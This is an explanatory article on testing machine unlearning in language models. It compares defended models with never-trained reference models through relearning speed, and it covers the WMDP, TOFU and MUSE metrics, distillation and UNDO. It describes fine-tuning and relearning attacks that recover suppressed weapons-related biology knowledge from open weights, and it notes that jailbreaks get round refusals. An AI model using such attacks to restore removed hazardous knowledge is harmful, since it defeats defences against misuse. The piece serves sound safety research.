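# Never-trained reference models as a test of whether knowledge has been removed from a language model

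## Why a low test score does not show that knowledge is gone

When developers treat a language model so that it "forgets" a body of knowledge, such as the virology that could help someone make a weapon, the model may lose the information, or its weights may still carry the information while its answers no longer show it. These two cases are hard to tell apart with an exam, because the answers are wrong in both. A proposed test compares the treated model with a never-trained reference model, which has the same design but was pretrained on data that leave out that knowledge. Researchers teach the forgotten material to both models and compare how fast they learn it. If the treated model still holds the information, it should learn faster.

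### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over a very large amount of text until the predictions are good. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens to pretrain models with 6.9 billion weights, which are small compared with commercial systems. Most of the facts a model can recite enter its weights during pretraining.

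Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller dataset and with smaller adjustments. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, that are often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. Companies fine-tune their models to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests.

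Anyone who has the weights can do the same, and developers of open-weight models publish them for download. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models this way with 305 million tokens of biology text related to weapons, roughly 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. A run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor how people use them or recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least filter the model's inputs and outputs.

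### How developers make a model "forget"

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusal. Machine unlearning instead tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Developers define the goal with two datasets, a forget set that represents the knowledge to be removed and a retain set that represents the abilities to be kept. Pretraining again without the forget set would achieve this directly, but Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call that prohibitively costly in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, so most methods fine-tune the finished model. Three of these methods recur throughout the literature.

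The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text; gradient ascent flips the sign and raises the loss on the forget set. Because this can wreck the rest of the model, developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination with the name gradient difference. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as

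Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain),

where a larger α protects the retained abilities more, and α = 0 gives bare gradient ascent.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. RMU pushes the activations in a few layers towards a random target on text from the forget set, and penalises any drift from the original activations on text from the retain set.

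*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breaking, which also acts on activations, through small weight matrices added at several layers. One part of its objective keeps the activations on benign text as they were. The other part makes the activations on harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to their original values, which is meant to disrupt what the model would have computed from that text.

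A model that has gone through any such treatment is called a defended model, whether or not the treatment removed any knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the gradient-based methods up to the middle of 2026 and found no family that produces the equivalent of a model retrained without the forget set.

### What the usual test measures

Most of this work takes its scores from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) of Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to make. The biosecurity part is called WMDP-Bio. Random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, rather than the information itself, so that the test would not help anyone build a weapon.

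The score is a proxy. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan. They checked the proxy against 122 biosecurity questions that were closer to the hazardous knowledge itself, and that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

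Multiple-choice tests can also reward test-taking heuristics. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, not far below the 50% that their own unfiltered model (the one that saw all the data) scored when they stopped training it. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. A score well above chance may owe much to such heuristics, and many published scores come from the original, uncorrected test.

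### A score that comes back

Li and colleagues had good reason to think that their method did more than hide knowledge. An early version of RMU, called CUT, lowered the WMDP-Bio score of the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's activations did barely better than chance. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts against a larger model, Yi-34B. The search jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500. This last test covered only two prompts, but its result agreed with the others.

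Later work contradicted much of that conclusion. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that the method mostly works by filling the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, with "junk" whenever the text is hazardous. That would explain the gibberish. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Some of that knowledge did not return, so RMU seems to have a second, deeper effect as well.

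Deeb and Roger gave the clearest demonstration by controlling where a model stored information. They trained it on random birth dates for invented people, updating only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. This put the birthdays in the first half. Then they froze that half and ran gradient difference on the second half only. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays, which the model was supposed to keep, was 82%.

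A model that had never been trained on any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2%, even after retraining. The defended model scored within four points of that, so it appeared to have forgotten them. But its first-half layers had not changed, and a short round of retraining brought its accuracy back to 83%. That retraining used a separate share of the forgotten birthdays, so it could not simply reteach the answers.

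Deeb and Roger engineered this case, and they say it is unclear how well it applies to knowledge that becomes hidden without deliberate engineering. But their tests on facts from ordinary pretraining gave similar results. After unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

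Circuit breaking does no better after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not focused on biology. A hospital or law firm adapting such a model to its own documents could accidentally remove the protection.

A low score can also mean that unlearning damaged the model more generally. Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes of unlearning by whether the retained abilities also decline and whether fine-tuning restores the forgotten ones. In some of their runs, where the model received a long series of removal requests, performance collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, and brief fine-tuning then restored both. In others the collapse was permanent. Developers want a lasting loss of the forget set and nothing else, and Xu and colleagues found only one case that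 seemed to achieve this.

Deeb and Roger concede that removal is a stronger standard than safety strictly requires, since making information very hard to reach might be enough. For a model on a company's own servers, a defence that no prompt can break would do. But they argue that people tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach, because nobody can try every jailbreak. If the model's weights are open, an attacker does not need a jailbreak.

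### The wrapper explanation

Most later papers on why fine-tuning can leave knowledge intact start from the explanation of Jain and colleagues, who studied models small enough to analyze in detail. In one experiment they pretrained a model on counting tasks, including counting the letter *a* in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. They chose the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, which meant the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

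That is more or less what happened when *b* had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was low. The model did badly on strings without the rigged pattern, but a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from its middle layers. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the old skill and impaired the new one. Jain and colleagues call the thin added computation a "wrapper". Since most unlearning is fine-tuning, it may well produce wrappers too, in the form of small changes near the output that block an answer the rest of the network still computes.

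Later work on toy models supports the idea in some cases. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a small network learns to report which attributes are present in an input, and further training then stops it from reporting one of them. In one class of these networks, resetting the output's bias, a single number, to its old value restored detection. The analysis also identifies conditions under which changing the bias cannot restore detection, because the further training has weakened the underlying representation as well.

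*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) adds that the length of the fine-tuning matters. Networks stop producing the unwanted rules early on, but at that point they can still relearn most of them much faster than a network starting from random weights. With much longer fine-tuning, that advantage disappears. Forgetting may therefore begin with a wrapper that hides the knowledge, and a developer who stops fine-tuning as soon as the score drops will tend to stop at that stage.

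### Is a hundred steps fast?

Relearning therefore seems like the natural test. One can fine-tune the defended model on the forgotten material and count the steps until its score returns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) even uses this delay as its measure of success.

If the score returns after 100 steps of fine-tuning, the result is hard to interpret. A model with a good grounding in general biology might learn a batch of new virology facts in 100 steps, and a higher learning rate reduces the number of steps for any model. The model also learns from the fine-tuning data, and Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model during testing. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning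 time, because without one the number of steps doesn't show whether the information was hidden or removed.

A never-trained model is an obvious candidate for that baseline. It has the same design and goes through the same fine-tuning, but it has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so its curve shows how long learning alone takes. Jain and colleagues included such a control in a 2023 experiment with models that write children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, used three variants of the training data to fine-tune them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a GPT-3.5 classifier, for the higher of the two learning rates they tried.

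| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended, filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Defended, filtering + randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Defended, filtering + mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Both models start at 12%, so a test before retraining would have shown no difference in their knowledge of plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the defended model scores 56% and the control 31%, though the control catches up by 3,000 steps. The figures are noisy (the third row goes from 88% down to 50% and up again), and results for plot twists may not carry over to virology. Still, the control helps interpret the 30-step result, because the same amount of retraining that recovers most of the defended model's lost performance is not enough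 to teach the control the twists.

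## What the never-trained model is a standard for

The idea behind the plot-twist control is older than language models and comes from data protection. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, who can withdraw at any time. When some do, researchers receive an email asking them to stop using those records. Researchers can easily delete a record from a file, but they may already have trained models on it. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) took up this problem in *Making AI Forget You* after one of them received such an email. They cite legal scholars who think that continued use of a model trained on deleted data could be illegal under some readings of European Union law.

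They count a deletion as successful if nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch without the record. Retraining on the remaining data always meets this standard, so they treat deletion purely as a problem of computing time. For k-means clustering, a simple method for sorting data points into groups, they found two algorithms that cut this time by a factor of more than 100 on average compared with the usual algorithm.

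Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, applied the same standard to neural networks that classify images. In one test, a network trained to recognise ten celebrities had to forget 100 photos of one of them. A network retrained without those photos still got about 85% of them right, because it had learned that person's face from other photos. A network retrained without any photos of that person got none right. The target for an edited network is therefore the retrained network's score, which may be far from zero. Golatkar and colleagues warn that crude forgetting can make the deleted images more noticeable to an attacker.

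### Deleting records and removing a subject

In a deletion request, the forget set and the retain set together make up all of the training data. In work on hazardous knowledge, they only represent unwanted and wanted abilities, so they need not be subsets of the training data (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*). For example, a developer might choose a few thousand virology papers as the forget set, while the same virology also appears in textbooks and lecture notes that the model read in pretraining.

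*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines untraining as undoing the influence of the listed examples, and unlearning as removing the behaviour they illustrate, wherever in the training data it came from. The two goals are the same if the list contains every example of the behaviour, but in practice a developer may be unable to write such a list. A model retrained without the few thousand papers would satisfy a deletion request exactly, but might still contain most of the virology knowledge. For hazardous knowledge, the reference therefore has to be a model whose pretraining data excluded the whole subject, as far as a filter can find it.

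That reference may also lack things the developer wanted to keep. If the virology papers taught the unfiltered model something useful about reading laboratory protocols, the reference may not have learned it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts this consequence. Under its definition, a method that preserves an ability learned from the forget set may be very useful as suppression or editing, but it isn't unlearning. Most developers of defences against misuse would happily use that method anyway. The reference is a standard for what the weights would contain without the data, but a poor one for how useful a defended model could be. It doesn't guarantee safety either, since an attacker can teach virology to a model that never saw any.

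### Two exact criteria

Researchers have defined "as if it had never seen the data" precisely in more than one way. D is the full training data, F is the part to be forgotten, and R is the rest. The training algorithm A takes data and returns weights, and the defence U takes weights and returns altered weights. Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, A(R) is a distribution of possible models.

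The retraining criterion is the one Ginart and colleagues use, here extended from a single record to a set:

U(A(D)) has the same distribution as A(R).

Golatkar and colleagues state a slightly looser version through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero only when the distributions p and q are identical. With w for the trained weights, they require

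KL( P(U(w) | D) ‖ P(U₀(w) | R) ) = 0.

U₀ is any processing of the retrained weights that does not use F. For example, a developer can add the same kind of random noise to both models. Replacing both sets of weights with the same constant would trivially satisfy the condition, so the developer must also require good performance on the retained data.

The information criterion of Deeb and Roger concerns a single question. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949, and that the training data had said so. If unlearning had removed the fact, the final weights would not be predictably different. Formally, let Y be the answer and θ the trained weights, which depend on Y. Then the condition is

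I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two years were equally likely beforehand, someone who could read the correct year from the weights with certainty would gain one bit. Someone who could only get it right 75% of the time would gain about 0.19 bits, which is still a failure. Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to answers that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge already rules out a WHO that is a million years old.

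For a fact that appears only in the forget set, the retraining criterion implies the information criterion. Suppose the defended weights follow the same distribution as the retrained weights, whatever the forgotten text said. Then a text with 1948 and a text with 1949 lead to the same distribution, so nobody can tell from the weights which one the model read. Golatkar and colleagues prove a general form of this, in which the KL divergence limits how much information anyone can extract about the forgotten data. The implication fails if the retained documents also mention the year, because the retrained model learns it from them.

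A model can also lose the knowledge without matching the never-trained model. Overwriting every weight with random numbers would destroy all trace of the founding year, but retraining would never produce such a useless model.

Neither condition is practical to check for a large language model. The retraining criterion compares distributions, but a developer has one defended model and perhaps one reference model. Golatkar and colleagues could estimate the distributions for a small logistic regression, a very simple classifier, because they could train it 100 times. Pretraining a language model 100 times would be far too expensive. Comparing the two models' weights doesn't help much, since networks with very different weights can produce the same outputs. Checking the information criterion would require a world in which the training data gave the other year.

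### Relearning speed as a third criterion

In 2020 Golatkar and colleagues used a quantity that is much easier to obtain, re-learn time, as a proxy for the information left in the weights. *Forgetting Outside the Box* defines it as the first epoch (one pass through the data) of fine-tuning at which an edited network's loss on the forgotten images falls below the original network's. Re-learn time had already been useful in their 2019 experiments, where networks trained on random labels for the forgotten images did well on the error test but recovered quickly in fine-tuning.

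The equivalent for language models counts tokens, which allows comparison between experiments that feed the model different amounts of text per step. The tokens to baseline of a model M, written T(M), is the number of fine-tuning tokens that M needs to reach the unfiltered model's score on the target knowledge. The relearning ratio is

relearning ratio = T(defended model) / T(reference model),

and the relearning criterion requires a ratio of at least 1, meaning that the defended model relearns no faster than the reference. *DETER* (2026), which studies a defence applied during pretraining, reports this ratio for medical knowledge. It counts the tokens of PubMed text (medical research papers) that each model needs to reach the unfiltered model's loss and divides by the count for a model pretrained on filtered data.

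In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the knowledge to remove. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, counting only the biology tokens, at 260,000 per step. A model treated with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's loss within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. A reference model pretrained without biology and its neighbouring subjects took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The relearning ratio for RMU is therefore about 0.14.

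A defended model that met the retraining criterion would relearn at the reference's speed, apart from chance variation. Golatkar and colleagues show that if two distributions of weights are identical, anything computed from the weights also has the same distribution for both. For a fixed attack, tokens to baseline is computed from the weights. Comparing the two speeds takes one reference and a few fine-tuning runs.

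The relearning criterion is weaker because it tests only one such quantity. A model may match the reference under one attack and far outperform it under another. The criterion also accepts any ratio above 1, even though a ratio of 3 would be strong evidence that the weights differ from those of a retrained model.

Relearning speed is less closely tied to the information criterion. It is evidence about what the weights contain, but other differences between the models can distort it. For example, a defended model could lose every virology fact and still relearn faster than the reference, just because it kept general biology knowledge that the filter had removed from the reference's training data.

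### Reading the ratio

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.0 on a set of virology papers that no model sees in fine-tuning. The table shows a reference model and three defended models. All four start from different losses, which must fall to 2.0.

| Model (invented) | Starting loss | Tokens to baseline | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.6 | 80 million | 1 |
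| Defended A | 3.1 | 8 million | 0.1 |
| Defended B | 2.6 | 76 million | 0.95 |
| Defended C | 3.4 | 240 million | 3 |

Before fine-tuning, A performs worse on virology than the reference, which was never trained on it. But A then needs only a tenth as many tokens as the reference to learn the subject, so its weights must contain something helpful that the reference lacks. If the comparison is fair, hidden knowledge is the most likely explanation. The ratio doesn't mean that 90% of the knowledge survived. Loss tends to fall quickly at first and slowly later, so a small remnant could save many tokens if it covers the part that takes longest to learn.

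B's result is consistent with removal, and it is the best result a defence can get on this test. Whether 0.95 differs from 1 depends on how much the count varies between repeated runs, which is why *DETER* averages over three. B might also have both hidden knowledge that speeds up relearning and general damage that slows it down, with the two effects roughly cancelling. B isn't necessarily safe either, because an attacker needs only 76 million tokens, about a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

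C learns virology three times more slowly than a model that never read any, so a lack of virology knowledge can't explain the difference. Something else must be slowing C down, such as damage to its general abilities or a defence designed to make fine-tuning difficult. *Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with image classifiers. Maximising a network's loss on one class of images made it forget them, and it then needed 77 epochs to relearn the class, 16 times as many as the 4.8 a retrained network needed. But its accuracy on the images it was supposed to retain was 14%, compared with 85% for the retrained network. C passes the relearning criterion as written, but a tester would still have no good grounds for saying that the virology is gone. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time partly because defences that slow fine-tuning can distort it.

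### What must be equal

The ratio reflects the target knowledge only if the two models differ in little else. Architecture is the easiest thing to match. The reference should have the same design, training recipe and number of weights, because larger models tend to learn more from each example.

Token count is harder to match, because filtering shortens the corpus. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so their filtered models trained more on other subjects and reached a lower loss on general topics than the unfiltered model. Lee and colleagues let the token count differ in their language experiment. The unfiltered model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the target knowledge, while the reference trained only on the English. In their arithmetic experiment, they replaced the unwanted multiplication and division problems with extra English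 text, so that both models trained for 1,000 steps.

The reference must train on either less text overall or more of the retained kind, so its training can't match the original model's in every other respect. Biology was 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, so the choice probably matters little there. Leaving out Korean without replacing it halves the reference's training.

The two models should also be trained on the same retained documents. Shilov and colleagues built one reference without the biology articles, which needed 85 million tokens to reach the baseline, and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and earth science, which needed 92 million. If someone mistook the first for a defended model and compared it with the second, the ratio would be 0.92, although nobody had tried to hide knowledge in either. Filters also miss some of the target text, so the reference is still trained on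 some of it.

Both models need the same fine-tuning data in the same mixture during the attack. The best learning rate for the reference may be a bad one for the defended model, so Lee and colleagues attack each model at several learning rates and take the strongest recovery. This keeps the attacker's effort equal instead of the settings. The reference should also go through the attack, because its score before the attack can be misleading.

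A model that recovers a removed fact during further training has not necessarily failed to forget it. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) show this in *When Forgotten Facts Return* for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that store facts as links between entities. A model retrained without certain facts partly recovers them as training continues, because it can infer them from the remaining facts. They therefore give the retrained model and a model edited to remove the facts the same further training. They count only what the edited model recovers beyond the retrained one as a failure to forget.

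Finally, both models must take the same test, and it must measure knowledge rather than a superficial feature of the outputs. A defence can produce a very high loss just by making typical biology words extremely improbable, which a small correction to the outputs would undo. Shilov and colleagues fit such a correction before they measure the loss. They also caution that loss may not reflect how well a model performs actual tasks, and their models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP. The ratio they calculate from Wikipedia loss may therefore differ from the ratio on an exam about dangerous biology.

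## Why copying the never-trained model's outputs is not enough

Many evaluations of unlearning compare the defended model's answers with the reference model's answers to the same questions but skip the relearning attack. This takes far less compute than fine-tuning both models. A model that never saw the data would answer like the reference, but a defended model might also do so while its weights still carry the facts.

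### A statistical test on invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a widely used benchmark of this kind, by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on all of them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the others. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data can't have included information about them, so building the reference takes only a short fine-tuning run.

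For each question q about a forgotten author, they compute

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/n) ÷ P(reworded correct answer | q)^(1/n),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and n is the number of tokens in that answer. The exponent stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. There are five wrong answers per question, and they keep the form of the sentence but change the fact, so that an author of historical fiction becomes an author of romance. Maini and colleagues reword the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A model that knows the fact should have a ratio well below 1, while a model that is guessing should be closer to 1.

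This gives one set of ratios for the defended model and one for the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A value below 0.05, the usual threshold, means the test distinguishes the defended model from the reference. Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, and none reached 0.05 when the forget set covered two authors. Some scored higher on larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable.

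A high forget quality means only that the test found no difference on one set of wordings. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-weight Llama model forget two of the authors. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.7 to −5.0. That still fails the test, since the threshold of 0.05 corresponds to about −1.3, but a researcher ranking methods by this score would record a large improvement. In the paper's sample outputs, the model still recited the training answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced the reworded answers with the original ones, the score fell to −31.

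They propose comparing the whole distribution of answers instead. For a given prompt, their measure is

FADE = KL(P_reference ‖ P_defended) + KL(P_defended ‖ P_reference),

which they estimate by sampling 100 answers per question and checking how likely each model finds the other's answers. By this measure, many unlearning methods that scored well on the usual tests left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning.

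### A test for traces of the deleted text

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books using their benchmark, *MUSE*. One of its six criteria is privacy leakage, which is whether an attacker can tell that the model was ever trained on the forgotten text. The attacker uses the fact that models usually predict text from their training data better than text they weren't trained on.

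The benchmark measures this with an AUC (area under the curve), here roughly the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random text it never saw. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker can do no better than guess. The score is then

PrivLeak = (AUC of defended model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference.

On the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47. Gradient difference scored 108%, or an AUC of about 0.98. The resulting model predicted the forgotten articles much worse than articles it had never seen, which also reveals that someone removed them. A strongly negative score means that the model still predicts the forgotten articles much better than unseen ones. The model before unlearning scored −99.8%.

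Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2% on the news articles, closer to zero than any other method and just outside the ±5% range that counts as a pass. But it also destroyed the model, which scored 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to remember, compared with 55 for the reference model. The benchmark detects this damage only because it measures retained knowledge separately.

As with the celebrity photos of Golatkar and colleagues, the lowest possible score is the wrong target, because the reference model itself scored 33 on questions about the forgotten news articles. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that a retrained model's likelihoods for the forgotten TOFU answers vary widely between questions. When asked which of an author's books most reflects his father's work as a radiologist, their retrained model made up a plausible title,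 "The X-Ray of Shadows". An objective that only lowers the likelihood of the right answer does not favor this over a string of repeated nonsense words.

Researchers still use both scores. *TULIP* (2026) computes forget quality for invented sales contracts as well as for TOFU, and *GROM* (2026) describes a PrivLeak of −3.8 on the news articles as close to the retrained model. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the attack behind PrivLeak can vary a lot with the choice of test texts. Lee, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't check whether someone could recover the information from the model's intermediate activations.

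### Matching the outputs almost exactly

A better metric might fix many of these problems, but every metric of this kind is computed from outputs. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that a classifier can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained network on every example and still differ from it internally. For example, if one network's last hidden layer is a rotated copy of the other's, its output layer can undo the rotation. The theorem shows that matching outputs can't establish whether knowledge has been removed. It doesn't by itself show that unlearned models retain any, because the internal difference needn't involve leftover knowledge.

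In one set of experiments, an unlearning method reduced an image classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept it at 99% on the rest, almost exactly like a retrained network. But on a measure of how similarly two networks represent the forgotten images, where 1 is the maximum, the unlearned network scored 0.52 against ten retrained networks, while another retrained network scored 0.80 against the same ten.

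Lee and colleagues, whose language and arithmetic models appeared in the previous section, tested whether this matters for relearning. Matching the reference's outputs is the best outcome that output training can aim for, so they trained the unfiltered model to copy those outputs directly instead of approximating the reference's behaviour with a forget set.

The language models had 100 million weights, and the target knowledge was Korean. The arithmetic models had 300 million weights, and the target knowledge was multiplication and division. The problems were simple, such as 12 + 7 or 36 / 9, and some were written as short stories about marbles or cookies.

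The copying procedure is distillation. A student model reads a text, and at each token its training compares its probabilities for the next token with those of a teacher, here the reference. The training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Lee and colleagues ran the language version for one full pass over the pretraining mixture, Korean included, so the student also learned to be as bad at Korean as the reference was. They did this with two students:

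- The matched model started from the unfiltered model's weights, which had already learned Korean.
- The fresh student started from random weights.

The divergence fell close to zero for both the matched model and the fresh student. Both students and the reference were then fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. The arithmetic experiment used about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. In both experiments, the matched model relearned much faster than the reference, while the fresh student relearned at close to the reference's speed. This held at every learning rate and for the strongest attack. The fresh student's relearning ratio would be near 1 and the matched model's well below 1.

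The students had the same teacher and distillation text and ended with almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Distillation changed those weights enough to alter the predictions but left something in them that made Korean easy to relearn. The experiment doesn't show which weights hold it or how much of the original Korean survived. Brief or gentle fine-tuning can't explain the failure to unlearn, because distillation covered as much text as the original pretraining and used the same peak learning rate. Results from toy networks in *Two Timescales of Forgetting* suggest that even more training might eventually erase the advantage.

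Some of the matched model's speed might come from general language skill rather than Korean, because it had read two billion tokens before the matching started and the fresh student had read none. Separating the two would require a model that had read two billion tokens of English alone before the matching. The arithmetic experiment helps somewhat, because its unfiltered model and reference had the same amount of pretraining, but the matched model still had more training in total than the reference. Most of the speed advantage probably comes from real hidden knowledge, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

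The matched model would do very well on any metric that compares outputs on this kind of text, including forget quality, PrivLeak and FADE. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) offers some support for judging a model by its outputs. It argues that users care about what a deployed model produces, not about its parameters. It also argues that a retrained model is an unreliable standard, because it can infer much of the removed material from other sources. For example, a model retrained without the Harry Potter novels can still work out a lot about them from Wikipedia. Matching outputs may be enough for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one with open weights.

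A model's behavior just after unlearning can also mislead in the other direction. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget a class of images, then trained them again on 20 examples for 50 steps. Every unlearned generator recovered less than the reference on handwritten digits but more than the reference on photos of celebrities. These were single runs, but they suggest that the only way to find out how a model relearns is to train it again. Some work on TOFU now does this, including *SHRED* (2026), which fine-tunes each unlearned model on 40 of the forgotten questions and compares its gain with a retrained model's gain from the same 40.

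### Distilling into fresh weights

Training a new student model may be a defence, because a model that starts from random weights has no old knowledge of the subject and can learn about it only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs contain no Korean, the student can't learn it.

In practice a developer has no reference to use as the teacher, and one who did could release it instead. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They unlearned Korean with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. They then trained a randomly initialised copy to match the unlearned model's outputs on the original, unlabelled pretraining text.

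These students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models that had taught them, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference. The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU student resisted less well than the MaxEnt student. Its teacher had 62% accuracy on the operations it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the ones it was supposed to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

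Filtering requires classifying all of the pretraining data, while this method requires labeling only enough text for the unlearning step, which here was less than 0.01% of that data. But the student trains for as many steps as the original model did, so the developer in effect has to pretrain twice.

### UNDO

Lee and colleagues designed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) to reduce this cost. Instead of starting the student from scratch, they damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation. The damage is

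θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N,

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the result is a new random network. Most of their runs used a small β. Take an unlearned weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212, so the formula mainly shrinks the old weights and adds a little noise. The undamaged unlearned model then teaches the damaged one until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has been through the pretraining data once.

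They score robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_reference − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the forgotten subject after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means that it held up as well as the reference. Greater damage gave greater robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The size of β mattered much less.

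At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute as the retraining. That figure is a ratio of training steps. It leaves out the original pretraining, which the developer has already done, and the extra compute needed to run the teacher at each step. A saving of 20–40% is useful, but UNDO still needs close to as much compute as pretraining.

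### From Korean to biosecurity

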